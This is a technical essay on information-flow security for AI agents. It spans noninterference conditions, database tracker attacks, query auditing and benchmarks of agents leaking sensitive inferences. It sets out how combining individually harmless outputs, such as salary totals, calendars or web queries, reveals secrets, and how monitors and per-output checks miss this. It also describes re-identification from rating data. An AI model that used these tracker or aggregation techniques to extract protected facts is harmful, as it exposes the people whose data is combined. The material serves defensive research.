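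Agents have feedback almost everywhere, in their tool calls, saved notes and exchanges with other agents. A realistic case similar to the odd-and-even example would be two agents that each publish a daily count of the messages they handled and send dummy messages to blur that count. If they send the dummies to each other, every dummy appears in both counts, so subtracting one count from the other removes the dummies and leaves the difference in outside requests.

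An operator therefore cannot conclude that the agent is secure by testing the model and each tool separately. The safest approach is to treat the whole loop, including the memory store, as one machine and compare what the observer sees at its boundary. Another approach is to remove the feedback, for example by having one model read the calendars and pass a summary to a second model that cannot ask for more. If both parts satisfied generalized noninterference, the combined system would too. Proving that each component is restrictive would also work in principle, but the proof requires claims about which contexts look the same, and the need for such claims already makes local respect hard to establish for a language model.

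### Interactive programs

Research on secure programming languages had mostly assumed that a program receives its secrets at the beginning, runs, and delivers its results at the end. In 2006, O'Neill and colleagues applied strategies to a small programming language whose programs can ask for input and produce output at any point. A run depends on the program, its starting values and each user's strategy. The low user must learn nothing about the high user's strategy.

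O'Neill and colleagues separate two reasons why a program might behave differently from one run to the next. Some choices have known probabilities, such as a coin flip, while others are unspecified, such as the order in which a computer schedules two tasks. Unspecified choices are a security risk because whatever eventually settles them may use a secret. For example, suppose a program reads a secret bit and then outputs 0 or 1, with no rule for choosing. The final version would be secure if it flipped a coin but insecure if it output the secret bit. O'Neill and colleagues therefore fix all the unspecified choices before the run starts and require the program to be secure for every way of fixing them.

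Clark and Hunt object that this condition is too strict when the randomness is there to hide something. Once x is fixed in advance, the XOR machine's low output depends directly on y, so the condition rejects both the unsafe machine, where the high user sees x before choosing y, and the safe one, where the high user sees x afterwards. The objection also applies to tests that run an agent twice with the same random seed and different secrets. If the answers differ, the secret affected the computation, but this does not prove that an observer who doesn't know the seed could learn anything.

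O'Neill and colleagues define security for programs whose random choices have known probabilities, and their definition carries over well to language models. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which for a language model include the choice of each word. The probability of a low view is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that produce it. The program is secure if each low view has the same probability under every high strategy. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that, by a result of Halpern and O'Neill, low users of a secure program cannot make their beliefs about the high strategy more accurate by using it.

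Strategies are much harder to handle than lists of inputs because a strategy must specify a response to every possible course of events. Clark and Hunt proved that lists are enough for testing deterministic programs. Suppose that two high strategies lead to different low views. We can run the program once with each strategy, record the inputs it supplies, and then rerun the program with each list fixed in advance. A deterministic program repeats the same steps, so the lists produce the same two views and reveal the same leak. In effect, a high user who knows a deterministic program can predict all its outputs, so waiting to see them before choosing inputs doesn't help. This argument fails for the XOR machine because x can change between runs. Clark and Hunt also proved that a tester can ignore random strategies, even for programs that make random choices, because any leak also shows up with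 deterministic strategies.

An operator can make a language model deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word. Testing with fixed inputs is then sufficient, but only if the tools and everything else in the loop are deterministic too. If a search engine's results change between runs, or a second agent samples its replies, the test must also cover strategies that choose inputs based on earlier outputs.

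Verifying these conditions is difficult in general. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, show that an algorithm can decide nondeducibility on inputs and on strategies for systems with finitely many states whose users share a clock. For arbitrary programs, O'Neill and colleagues point out that no procedure can correctly classify every program as secure or insecure. They offer programming rules that exclude all insecure programs but also some secure ones.

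Their model also assumes that every input the program requests eventually arrives. *Securing interactive programs* (2012) shows that programs secure under this assumption can leak whether an input was present, and that programs running side by side can magnify such a leak until it reveals a whole secret. An agent that asks the banker a question and carries on differently if no answer comes could leak in this way. Clark and Hunt also describe a program that always answers the low user if a secret bit is 1, but may run forever without answering if it is 0. Their definition accepts this program, although a low user who could tell that no answer would come would learn the bit.

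### Choosing a condition for an agent that samples its text

The 99 percent channel and the XOR machine together separate the conditions quite well. Both systems leak, so a suitable condition should reject both:

| Condition | 99 percent channel | XOR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeducibility | Accepts | Accepts |
| Generalized noninterference, in McLean's version | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nondeducibility on strategies | Accepts | Rejects |
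| Restrictiveness | Accepts | Rejects |
| Probabilistic noninterference with fixed inputs | Rejects | Accepts |
| Probabilistic noninterference with strategies | Rejects | Rejects |

Conditions based only on what is possible are nearly useless for a language model. Unless the operator cuts off improbable words, the model gives every text at least a tiny probability. An agent might write "the deal is moving" in 99.9 percent of weeks with a deal and in one in a billion weeks without one. It would still satisfy nondeducibility, because the line could appear when there is no deal.

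The condition that fits is probabilistic noninterference with strategies, applied to the whole loop. For every low strategy k, any two high strategies g and g′, and every low view v,

P(v | g, k) = P(v | g′, k).

If the observer is the recipient of the briefing, k describes the recipient's follow-up questions, which may depend on earlier answers. The strategies g and g′ describe how the deal team and its systems respond when the agent queries them. A test that always sends the same questions tries only one k, and may miss a leak that appears only when the recipient follows up on a hint.

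If the observer is the agent, k is the agent's way of choosing tool calls. The condition has to hold for every k, so tools that satisfy it remain safe when the operator replaces the model with a more capable one. A test with a single model does not guarantee this, because the next model may make tool calls that the tested model did not make.

The equation requires exact equality. A language model will almost always give the next word slightly different probabilities if one tool result in its context changes. An agent that has read about the deal and then writes to the recipient will therefore nearly always fail the test, even if a reader would need thousands of briefings to notice the difference.

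## Why approving each output separately does not protect a fact

Suppose that an agent can call two tools that share a random bit r, which comes from a fair coin flip. The first tool returns r. The second returns r XOR s, where s is a secret bit that is 1 if there is a deal and 0 if there isn't. The possible results are:

| Secret s | Coin flip r | First tool returns | Second tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
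| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither result alone reveals anything about s. The first is a coin flip that has nothing to do with the deal, and the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever s is. A tester who examined each tool separately would find that both satisfy probabilistic noninterference exactly. But an agent that calls both tools can tell whether there is a deal by comparing the results, which are the same if there is no deal and different if there is one.

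Checking outputs in pairs would catch this case but miss similar ones with more outputs. Suppose nine tools return independent coin flips and a tenth returns the XOR of all nine flips and s. Any nine of the ten results are independent of s, but all ten together reveal it. Cryptographers use this construction to split a secret among people who must all cooperate to recover it.

The condition must therefore hold for the observer's whole view. A reviewer can still approve outputs one at a time, but each check has to take the earlier outputs into account. For outputs v₁, v₂ and so on, the requirement at step i is

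P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁, s) = P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁).

The first tool passes this check, but the second fails if the agent has already called the first, because anyone who knows r and s can predict the second tool's result with certainty.

Checking each output separately would be enough under Goguen and Meseguer's original condition. In a deterministic system, if changing the secret never changes any single output, it cannot change the list of outputs either. The second tool would fail that condition, as the XOR cipher does. But most organisations do not check outputs this strictly. They release results that depend on protected data as long as each one looks harmless, and an observer can then combine them.

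### Salary totals and trackers

Statisticians and database researchers studied this problem decades before anyone built an agent. Suppose a personnel database gives out salary totals but no individual salaries. The 20 employees earn 1,200,000 in total, and the 19 who did not join in 2019 earn 1,130,000, so the one who did must earn 70,000. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), give a similar example in which a department has only one female professor, and her salary is the total for all professors minus the total for the men.

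The same subtraction works when a language model turns the user's questions into database queries. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a framework for making such interfaces safer, covers attacks including "aggregation inference". One of its queries asks for the students without a disability, which lets anyone who has the full list of students identify those with one.

An obvious defence is for the database to refuse totals for small groups. It must also refuse totals for very large groups, since a total for 19 people out of 20 exposes the one left out. Suppose it now answers only for groups of 3 to 17 people, which rules out both questions above.

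In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how to get around such limits. The questioner adds other people to the small group to make it large enough, then subtracts them again. This requires a condition, called a general tracker, that divides the database into two fairly large parts. In the personnel database, "works in sales" will do:

| Total salary of everyone who … | People | Answer |
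|---|---|---|
| works in sales | 9 | 500,000 |
| does not work in sales | 11 | 700,000 |
| joined in 2019 or works in sales | 9 | 500,000 |
| joined in 2019 or does not work in sales | 12 | 770,000 |

The first two answers add up to the total for all staff. The last two count everyone once and the person who joined in 2019 a second time, so they exceed that total by this person's salary:

500,000 + 770,000 − 1,200,000 = 70,000.

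Every answer covers at least nine people. The questioner doesn't need to know whether the person works in sales, and can use the same tracker on anyone else.

If a database of n people refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, any condition that matches between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that one exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. With k = 3, a single field with seven different values, such as job title, would be enough. They also cite Jan Schlörer's finding that if all values in a field are equally likely, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups work as trackers, so a questioner can probably find one by guessing. Size limits strict enough to make the database secure would make it useless. They conclude that a database cannot both keep individual records completely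 secret and give exact statistics for arbitrary groups.

An agent could carry out this attack by accident. If a manager asks it to compare pay by department and year of joining, it may request nearly the same totals and put the 70,000 in a chart.

### Remembering earlier answers

Trackers work because the database checks each question separately from earlier ones. In query auditing, an auditor keeps the earlier questions and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with the earlier answers, would reveal something protected. Denning and Schlorer describe one such algorithm, the "audit expert" of Chin and Özsoyoğlu. It represents each answered question as a row of zeros and ones, with one column per person. Subtracting the row for the 19 staff from the row for all 20 leaves a single 1, in the column of the person who joined in 2019, which shows the auditor that answering both questions would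 expose that person's salary.

Each update takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, which Denning and Schlorer consider potentially practical for small databases. The audit expert catches only the exact disclosure of one person's value, so a close estimate can get through. It may also refuse more questions than necessary, depending on their order. Finding the largest set of statistics that is safe to release is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P equals NP. A cruder rule, which refuses questions about groups that overlap too much with earlier ones, stops trackers but makes most statistical work impossible. For example, it would not allow a total for all staff alongside a total for the men.

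The auditor also has to know what the observer knows. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives equations that we can apply to a deal. Suppose an observer learns three facts about four employees: exactly one of Will, Xenia and Yusuf is working on the deal, exactly one of Yusuf and Zoe is, and exactly one of Xenia and Zoe is. If the unknowns could be any numbers, as an auditor of salary totals would assume, these equations would not determine any of the four. But the observer knows that each person either works on the deal or doesn't, and can therefore work out that Will and Zoe are on it and the other two are not.

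Even a refusal can reveal the secret. In an example by Kobbi Nissim that Shmatikov presents, a questioner learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest, but the auditor refuses to answer. If the largest were more than 5, the auditor would have answered, because the answer would not have revealed which number was the largest or what the other two were. The questioner can therefore infer that all three numbers are 5.

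Simulatable auditing prevents this by basing each decision only on the questions and the answers already given. The questioner could then predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new, but the auditor has to refuse more often. After giving the sum of 15, it must refuse to give the largest number even if the numbers are 1, 5 and 9, because they could have been 5, 5 and 5, and the answer would then reveal all three. An agent that declines to discuss the banker's calendar only in weeks with a deal makes the same mistake as the first auditor, because its refusal reveals that there is a deal.

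Keeping a query history creates a privacy risk, because it gives whoever runs the database a record of everything its users asked. Private inference control, which David Woodruff and Jessica Staddon proposed in 2004, uses cryptography to let a server block revealing combinations of queries without learning what the user is retrieving. This would suit agents, whose queries can reveal private information. But every query requires more computation, and somebody still has to specify which combinations to block. The history must also cover everyone who might share answers. If two colleagues each ask one of the original salary questions, or an operator divides the questions between two agents, neither history contains a combination that the server would block.

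Controlled query evaluation extends auditing from totals to logical conclusions. In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015), a policy specifies the sensitive information, and a censor distorts or withholds any answer that might let users infer it. Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* requires this protection to hold even if users combine the answers with earlier ones and with what they already knew. Their censors may refuse to answer, lie, or do both.

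*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) requires the answers from data containing secrets to match the answers from at least one set of data containing none. This criterion resembles noninterference, but because one match is enough, it is closer to nondeducibility and does not limit how probable the secret can become. Some versions of the problem are coNP-complete in the size of the data, which again rules out an algorithm that is efficient in all cases unless P equals NP.

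One type of censor in the 2015 paper answers every question truthfully, but from a version of the data that leaves out whatever could violate the policy. This is attractive for agents because it works no matter how well the agent reasons. But whoever produces that version must first know which entries help reveal the secret.

### The dilemma in the calendar case

With salaries, everyone knows how the totals depend on the individual amounts. Nobody has a formula for how calendars depend on deals, and the tester has to decide whether to model this dependence at all. The argument that neither choice gives a useful test runs as follows:

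1. Noninterference protects only the high inputs of the machine under test.
2. The tester must either leave the deal out of the machine or include it as a high input.
3. If the tester leaves it out and treats the calendars as low inputs, no briefing based only on the calendars can violate the condition, whatever it reveals.
4. If the tester includes it, the calendars become outputs that depend on the deal, because people book meetings to work on it.
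5. A useful calendar shows when people are busy, so it will look different in weeks with a deal.
6. The condition therefore fails for any observer who can read a useful calendar.

The first three steps follow from the definition. The fifth is an empirical claim, and an office could try to make it false by showing every meeting only as "busy". This would hide the shared code name but would still show that the banker and the legal team are busy at the same hours.

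Suppose four such overlaps occur in 30 percent of weeks with a deal and 15 percent of weeks without one. If 5 percent of weeks have a deal, an observer who sees the overlaps should raise the probability of a deal to about 9.5 percent. With the code names visible, the same calculation gave about 61 percent. Most organisations would consider this reduction a large improvement, but noninterference fails in both cases. The fifth step is hard to deny, but only because the condition treats a weak hint as a failure. A rule that permits limited release could accept the "busy" calendar and reject the original one.

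The last step applies only to observers who can read the calendars. If the recipient of the briefing cannot read them, the dilemma is much weaker, because the test can then distinguish an agent that keeps the deal out of the briefing from one that does not.

In an office with open calendars, the recipient could already have discovered the deal by comparing two calendars, but would probably never have thought to. Noninterference does not account for effort. If the recipient's view includes the calendars, a line the agent derived entirely from them adds no information, even though the recipient learns of the deal only because the agent compared them.

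The failure in step 6 is still a correct result. It means the office cannot let everyone read the calendars and also keep every trace of the deal from them. This fault is in the office's permissions and would remain if the organisation switched the agent off. The test therefore helps decide who should have access to what, but in this setting it cannot help anyone choose between two agents.

### Why labels miss the combination

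Labels might seem to avoid the dilemma because they don't require a model of where the data came from. Most labelling systems follow a model by Dorothy Denning, who also co-wrote the tracker paper. The labels form an ordered structure called a lattice, and anything that a program computes from two items receives the lowest label that is at least as high as both of theirs. Writing this operation as ⊔,

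low ⊔ high = high, but low ⊔ low = low.

The second equation is the gap through which the line about the deal passes in an office with open calendars.

With the two tools at the start of this section, the outcome depends on where the labelling begins. A system that tracks s through the second tool labels the result high, since the tool computed it from s. But if the tool belongs to another company, the system receives only the finished bit. A reviewer who examines that bit by itself will find it perfectly random and may label it low, and the system will then label the agent's reconstruction of s low too. The calendars are like this second case, because the deal influenced them through people's decisions to book meetings, which people made before any program could attach a label.

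An organisation could give the pair of calendars a higher label than either has individually. But then a combination's label could no longer be computed from the labels of its parts, so people would have to work out which combinations need a higher one. Twenty sources have 1,048,555 combinations of two or more, most of them harmless.

### Naming the conclusion, separating sources, tracking history

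Rules for classified information allow combinations to be labelled. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed a connection that met the standard for classification and that no item revealed on its own. Several low items can then form a high document, which fills the gap in the lattice. The decision depends on what the compilation reveals, so nobody has to list every dangerous combination in advance. But someone has to recognise the connection, and an official who reviews a finished document can spend much longer on this than a program that checks thousands of agent outputs an hour.

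An organisation could instead name the restricted fact beforehand, for example by forbidding any statement that the bank is negotiating with a particular company. If this rule goes into the agent's instructions, the agent learns about the deal. A separate checker could hold the rule, but that adds another place the secret could leak from, and the checker's refusals may reveal the secret in the same way as the auditor's. Naming the fact also does not protect facts the organisation has not thought of.

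*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to what language models infer about them, proposes controls on the inferred claims. It notes that limiting what users disclose cannot fully solve the problem, because users struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their text. Under the proposal, the system would treat each inference as a claim derived from particular evidence, and restrict when it may generate, keep or pass on that claim. In the calendar case, the note "these two are probably working on an acquisition" could carry a high label even though its sources have low ones. This works best if the agent writes the conclusion down. If the agent only moves the banker's meetings to the top of the briefing because it has guessed that they are important, there is no explicit claim to label.

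Another option is to limit which sources an agent may combine. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) lists this among the requirements for a secure system, which should enforce such limits before it returns a combined result. For the two tools, a simple and exact rule would forbid anyone from seeing both results. A rule against reading the banker's and the legal team's calendars together would block the original inference, but the agent might find the same pattern in travel bookings or meeting-room reservations. The rule would also prevent the agent from arranging an ordinary meeting between the two teams.

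Census agencies have long separated data in this way. Before publishing a table, they remove sensitive entries and then enough harmless ones to prevent readers from recovering the sensitive entries by subtraction. Denning and Schlorer note that choosing which entries to remove takes a lot of computation and that changes to the database can quickly make the choice obsolete. Calendars change every day, and each new meeting might connect two sources that nobody previously had reason to keep apart.

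Tallam gives an example that shows another difficulty with withholding sources. An analyst asks several agents for a summary of a company's liabilities, and the agent that retrieves the documents has no access to a restricted memo about one of the liabilities. Tallam argues that the analyst may be given a partial summary, but that it must not be presented as complete. This is sensible, since the analyst might otherwise make a bad decision. However, a notice that something is missing is also an output. If the notice appears only when a restricted memo exists, it reveals that the memo exists.

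The third option is to track what the agent has already read, which requires a history of much more than the files it opened. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that an agent's queries, the rows it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools and its written reasoning can all contain sensitive information. The survey therefore extends the aggregation problem from a single data store to an agent's whole run. The history also needs to include notes that the agent saved last week.

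Tallam cites a monitor called PCAS, which records how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another and blocks actions that violate a set of rules. It raised compliance with those rules from 48 to 93 percent. This is good evidence that a program can enforce stated rules better than a model left to follow them, but somebody still had to write the rules. The monitor would not block the line about the deal unless one of them prohibited combining the two calendars.

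Surapani and colleagues also mention query budgets, which limit how many requests an agent can make, and human approval for risky conclusions. A budget slows an agent that has to try thousands of queries, but the two-tool attack needs only two calls. Human approval has the same problem as classification, because the person has to recognise that an innocent-looking sentence reveals a deal.

### Do the database methods carry over to agents?

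Researchers agree that the old problem has returned, but differ on how much the old solutions can help. Surapani and colleagues accept the comparison only in principle, because trackers depend on a fixed set of data and statistical queries, whereas an agent combines changing results from many different tools and reasons about them in ordinary language. They conclude that query auditing and added noise "do not translate directly" to agents. *SAFENLIDB* draws a closer connection by applying the categories of database attacks to language-model interfaces. The two positions are compatible because they concern different tools. An agent that requests salary totals from a database is still sending statistical queries, and the audit expert can check them whether or not a language model wrote them. It cannot check an agent's use of a mailbox in the same way, because there are no equations to solve.

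Adding noise that changes a salary total by a few thousand may hide what one person earns while keeping the total useful to a manager, but a calendar entry that is off by a few hours is wrong. The office could blur the pattern by adding fake meetings, but then colleagues could no longer rely on the calendar to find a free hour.

Tallam calls the problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case" and gives three reasons why agents make it harder. The function that combines the sources is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The agent may discover new sources as it works, so the system may not have a complete list in advance of the ones it will combine. And the person who asked for the result may not know which sources went into it.

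The first of these reasons matters less if the tool results together satisfy probabilistic noninterference with strategies, which protects the secret however capable the model is. The second is more serious, because an agent that finds a new source makes any earlier analysis of its view incomplete. Even with a fixed list of sources, checking the condition for a deal would be difficult, because the tester must know how likely each pattern of meetings, messages and bookings is with and without a deal. In the salary database, this information comes from the definition of a total. In an office, somebody would have to estimate it from past deals or create artificial offices where only the deal changes.

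## Experiments on agents that combine permitted information

Several research groups have built artificial settings where they know the secret and an agent can infer it from permitted outputs. Most of their experiments change the model, its instructions or its training, but not the secret. Three of the studies together cover an observer who reads the agent's answer, an outside service that receives the agent's queries, and a questioner who collects replies from several agents.

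### Conclusions that end up in the answer

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks a personal assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant reads a bank statement with a restaurant charge, a calendar with a matching lunch appointment, a contact list showing that the lunch guest is a recruiter at a competitor, and a search history that includes "non-compete validity". It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

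Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, consists of 1,000 cases that meet three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive, and the task does not require it.
2. No single tool result supports the conclusion.
3. At least two tool results together support it.

The researchers started each TOP-Bench case with a sensitive conclusion, based on a privacy law or policy, and split it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment into a tool result that also contained something the task needed, added unrelated tools to bring the total to six, and wrote an ordinary request that did not ask for the conclusion. An agent that gathers what the task requires therefore also gathers all the fragments it needs to infer the conclusion. A noninterference test with the agent as observer would fail in every case, and TOP-Bench measures only whether the conclusion appears in the agent's answer.

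Each run has two stages. The model first reads the request and the six tool descriptions and chooses its tools. It then receives stored results from those tools and writes the answer. Two models that choose the same tools see identical results, so any difference between their answers comes from the models. Unlike the agent with the two calendars, however, a model cannot use the first tool's result to choose its second. Qiao and colleagues tested whether this limitation affected leakage by letting two of the models request one tool at a time. Leakage was 85.5 percent, compared with 85.9 percent in the two-stage version.

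Across six models, the average completion rate was 98.0 percent, and 88.6 percent of the answers stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion. The best model, GPT-5.4, leaked in 86.4 percent of cases. Leakage rose from 78.7 percent in cases with two essential tools to 93.4 percent in cases with five, possibly because an answer that draws on five results repeats more of what they contain.

The models could have completed the tasks without leaking. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same two tools and received the same results. Both correctly reported that two records matched, but Qwen3-32B also explained that a code in the records referred to the person's criminal justice status.

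The first runs had the models' reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, average leakage for four of the models fell from 89.4 to 81.4 percent. The reasoning contained the conclusion in 82.4 percent of cases. Usually the conclusion appeared in both the reasoning and the answer, but in 11 percent of cases it appeared only in the reasoning and in 10 percent only in the answer. An operator who monitored only the reasoning would therefore miss some answers that disclose the conclusion.

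Instructions reduced leakage only a little. Qiao and colleagues tried telling the models to report only what the task required, to stay within the purpose and recipient of the request, or to follow privacy law. With reasoning off, leakage stayed above 86 percent under all three instructions. With reasoning on, the most effective instruction reduced it to 69.8 percent.

They also developed a training method, TOP-Align, which first shows a model 1,500 safe answers and then 1,800 pairs of a good and a bad answer. The bad answers include needless refusals as well as leaks, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. On 500 separate cases, Qwen3-32B leaked in 78.4 percent before this training and 64.8 percent after it, while completion fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The best instruction reduced leakage only to 74.0 percent.

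All these figures depend on language models acting as judges of whether a tool result supports a conclusion. In one published case, the conclusion is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". This counts as sensitive because it is communication metadata, though few people would mind others knowing it. One tool result shows that a coded marker is present, and another explains the code. The first result also contains the hint "packet endpoint route marker", yet the judge was highly confident that this result alone did not support the conclusion. Anyone who reads the hint should consider the conclusion at least somewhat more likely. The second condition is therefore much weaker than probabilistic noninterference for each result, which the two tools with the shared coin flip satisfied exactly.

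Human reviewers checked 30 percent of the cases. They agreed with the judge 94 percent of the time on the three conditions and 90.3 percent of the time on completion and leakage, so the judge seems to apply its criteria fairly reliably. However, the leakage judge receives only the conclusion and the answer. It has no information about who will read the answer, so it counts a leak even if the reader already knows the fact.

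The cases are also synthetic, and Qiao and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often such leaks happen in deployed systems. The 88.6 percent rate applies to cases that the researchers designed to make a sensitive conclusion easy to infer. It is good evidence that these models rarely withhold such a conclusion by default.

### Queries that reveal private documents

In MosaicLeaks, a benchmark by Gurung, Gella and colleagues, an agent works through 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer helps to find the next. The adversary sees the agent's web searches but never its answer. In one example, the agent finds that online traffic at a company called Lee's Market grew by 15 percent in 2020, a figure it needs for a later web search on another subject. An adversary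 who sees two searches about Lee's Market's traffic, followed by one that mentions 15 percent, can infer that the traffic grew by that amount.

The adversary is a language model that receives all the agent's web queries in order, but not the private documents or the agent's reasoning and answers. It tries to work out what the agent is researching, to answer questions about the documents, and to make true claims about them without being given any questions. A task counts as leaking if at least one of the adversary's answers or claims about the documents is fully or partly correct. Correctly guessing what the agent is researching does not count as a leak.

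Six models leaked information in 9.7 to 42.9 percent of tasks. Gemma4-31B-IT leaked least and solved the most tasks, so good performance does not require queries that leak information. Instructing Gemma4-31B-IT to avoid leaking reduced its rate from 9.7 to 1.9 percent, but StepFun-3.5-Flash leaked in about 40 percent of tasks with or without the instruction.

Gurung and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. One version received rewards only for finding the right documents. The other also received penalties for revealing queries:

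| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Tasks solved | Tasks with leakage | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Original with privacy instruction | 44.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
| Trained for performance | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for performance and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for performance alone made the agent search more, which gave the adversary more queries to draw inferences from. The privacy instruction seems to have helped mainly by making the agent search less, and the agent solved fewer tasks as a result. Privacy training changed what the queries contained. The share naming the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 percent, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 percent. The privacy-trained agent searched more than the original model but revealed much less.

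The penalty works on each batch of queries that the agent sends. A classifier estimates the probability that the queries leak something private, and the penalty is the larger of two amounts. The first is how far the batch's own score exceeds 0.5. The second is how much the batch raises the combined score of the recent queries, counting only the part above 0.5. Suppose a batch scores 0.3, the earlier queries score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.9. The first amount is 0, but the second is

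0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.4 for a batch that looks harmless by itself. This approximates checking each output in light of the earlier ones. The experiment shows that the earlier queries matter, since leakage was 15.1 percent instead of 6.5 percent when the researchers used only the first amount as the penalty.

In a simpler method, a program removed from each web query any names and figures that the agent had seen in the private documents. This cut the original model's leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 percent without reducing the number of tasks it solved. Removing every named entity from the privacy-trained model's queries lowered leakage to 1.1 percent, but the model then solved only 52.6 percent of tasks. The 1.1 percent leakage rate suggests that lucky guesses account for little of the original 34 percent.

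The amount of leakage measured depends heavily on the adversary. StepFun-3.5-Flash served as the adversary, judged its success and supplied the examples for training the classifier, so the trained agent might have learned only to evade that model. To check this, Gurung and colleagues used Opus 4.7 as adversary and judge on 100 of the tasks. Measured leakage was higher for every version of the agent, but their order was the same, with 52.0 percent for the original, 75.7 percent after performance training and 14.3 percent after privacy training.

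Opus 4.7 could also tell what the privacy-trained agent was researching in 75.7 percent of tasks, while StepFun-3.5-Flash could in 19.0 percent. More generous judging may explain some of this difference. This leak is still a serious weakness for an organisation with a secret deal, because a search engine operator who can tell that the agent is researching a merger has learned most of what matters. The headline figure of 6.5 percent excludes this kind of leak.

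Leakage rates in practice could be higher or lower. The researchers discarded many questions that an agent could research without putting private information in its queries, which makes leakage more likely than in everyday work. Their adversary sees every query from one task and nothing else, while a real search engine may see queries from many tasks mixed together. The documents come from only three fictional companies, and the training experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters.

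### A questioner who combines the replies

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies agents that protect data from another agent. Each defending agent holds one table, such as names by customer number, purchases by customer number, or insurance claims. In the paper's example, the other agent combines the tables and learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. It infers that he is worried about his heart, which is not recorded in any of the tables.

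The questioner receives a correct plan in advance that specifies which agent to ask for each kind of record and how to connect the replies, so an attack cannot fail because the questioner lacked a plan. The 119 scenarios include both sensitive inferences and harmless ones that also require several tables, so a defender cannot get a perfect score by refusing every question.

The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what it is trying to find out, and refuses if the questions seem to be building towards a sensitive combination. In the "collaborative consensus" defence, the agents share their records of the conversation and vote on each query, and a single vote against answering is enough to block it. In the table, the first number is the percentage of sensitive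 inferences that the questioner failed to make, and the second is the percentage of harmless inferences that succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Collaborative consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The first row shows that step-by-step reasoning gave Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro no real protection. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner made 68.9 percent of both the sensitive and the harmless inferences. The questioner would probably have failed to make the 31.1 percent counted as blocked anyway. GPT-5 was the only model that clearly distinguished sensitive from harmless inferences without further help.

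Agents using theory of mind blocked most attacks but also refused more harmless questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate for harmless inferences fell by 13 percentage points. Collaborative consensus blocked slightly fewer attacks but did not lower that rate compared with step-by-step reasoning. Repeated voting may explain much of its protection. When a single Qwen3-32B agent voted several times and refused if any vote was negative, it blocked 97.1 percent of sensitive inferences, but only 57.4 percent of harmless ones succeeded. Sharing records with other agents therefore seems to help mainly by preventing unnecessary refusals.

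The instructions for both defences tell the agents which combination of data is sensitive, information that many organisations would not have. In the calendar case, somebody would already have had to warn the agents about combining the banker's calendar with the legal team's. Even when the researchers told step-by-step agents which combination was sensitive and gave them the earlier queries, Qwen3-32B blocked only 29.8 percent of sensitive inferences, while GPT-5 blocked 92.1 percent.

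The questioner was always the same model, Qwen3-32B, so a more capable one might do better. Patil and colleagues also count an attack as blocked if the questioner does not reach the final inference, so a refusal that reveals some information, like those of the query auditors, would still count as a success for the defence.

### Identifying people from weak cues

Identifying the person behind an anonymous record also involves inference from combined information, and researchers can often check the answer. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings published by Netflix in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave an agent a few of one person's ratings, with small errors in the scores and dates, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record in 79.2 percent of cases, compared with 56.0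 percent for the original specialised method and 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97 percent of the time.

The InferLink benchmark keeps the data fixed and changes the request. Each case has two tables of ten people, and exactly one person appears in both. When asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 percent. When the models were asked to find a match, the rates rose to 92 and 85 percent, respectively. The tables allowed the same inference every time, so these differences reflect the models' behavior. A privacy instruction reduced Claude 4.5's rate on ordinary requests to 7 percent, with a small loss in task completion.

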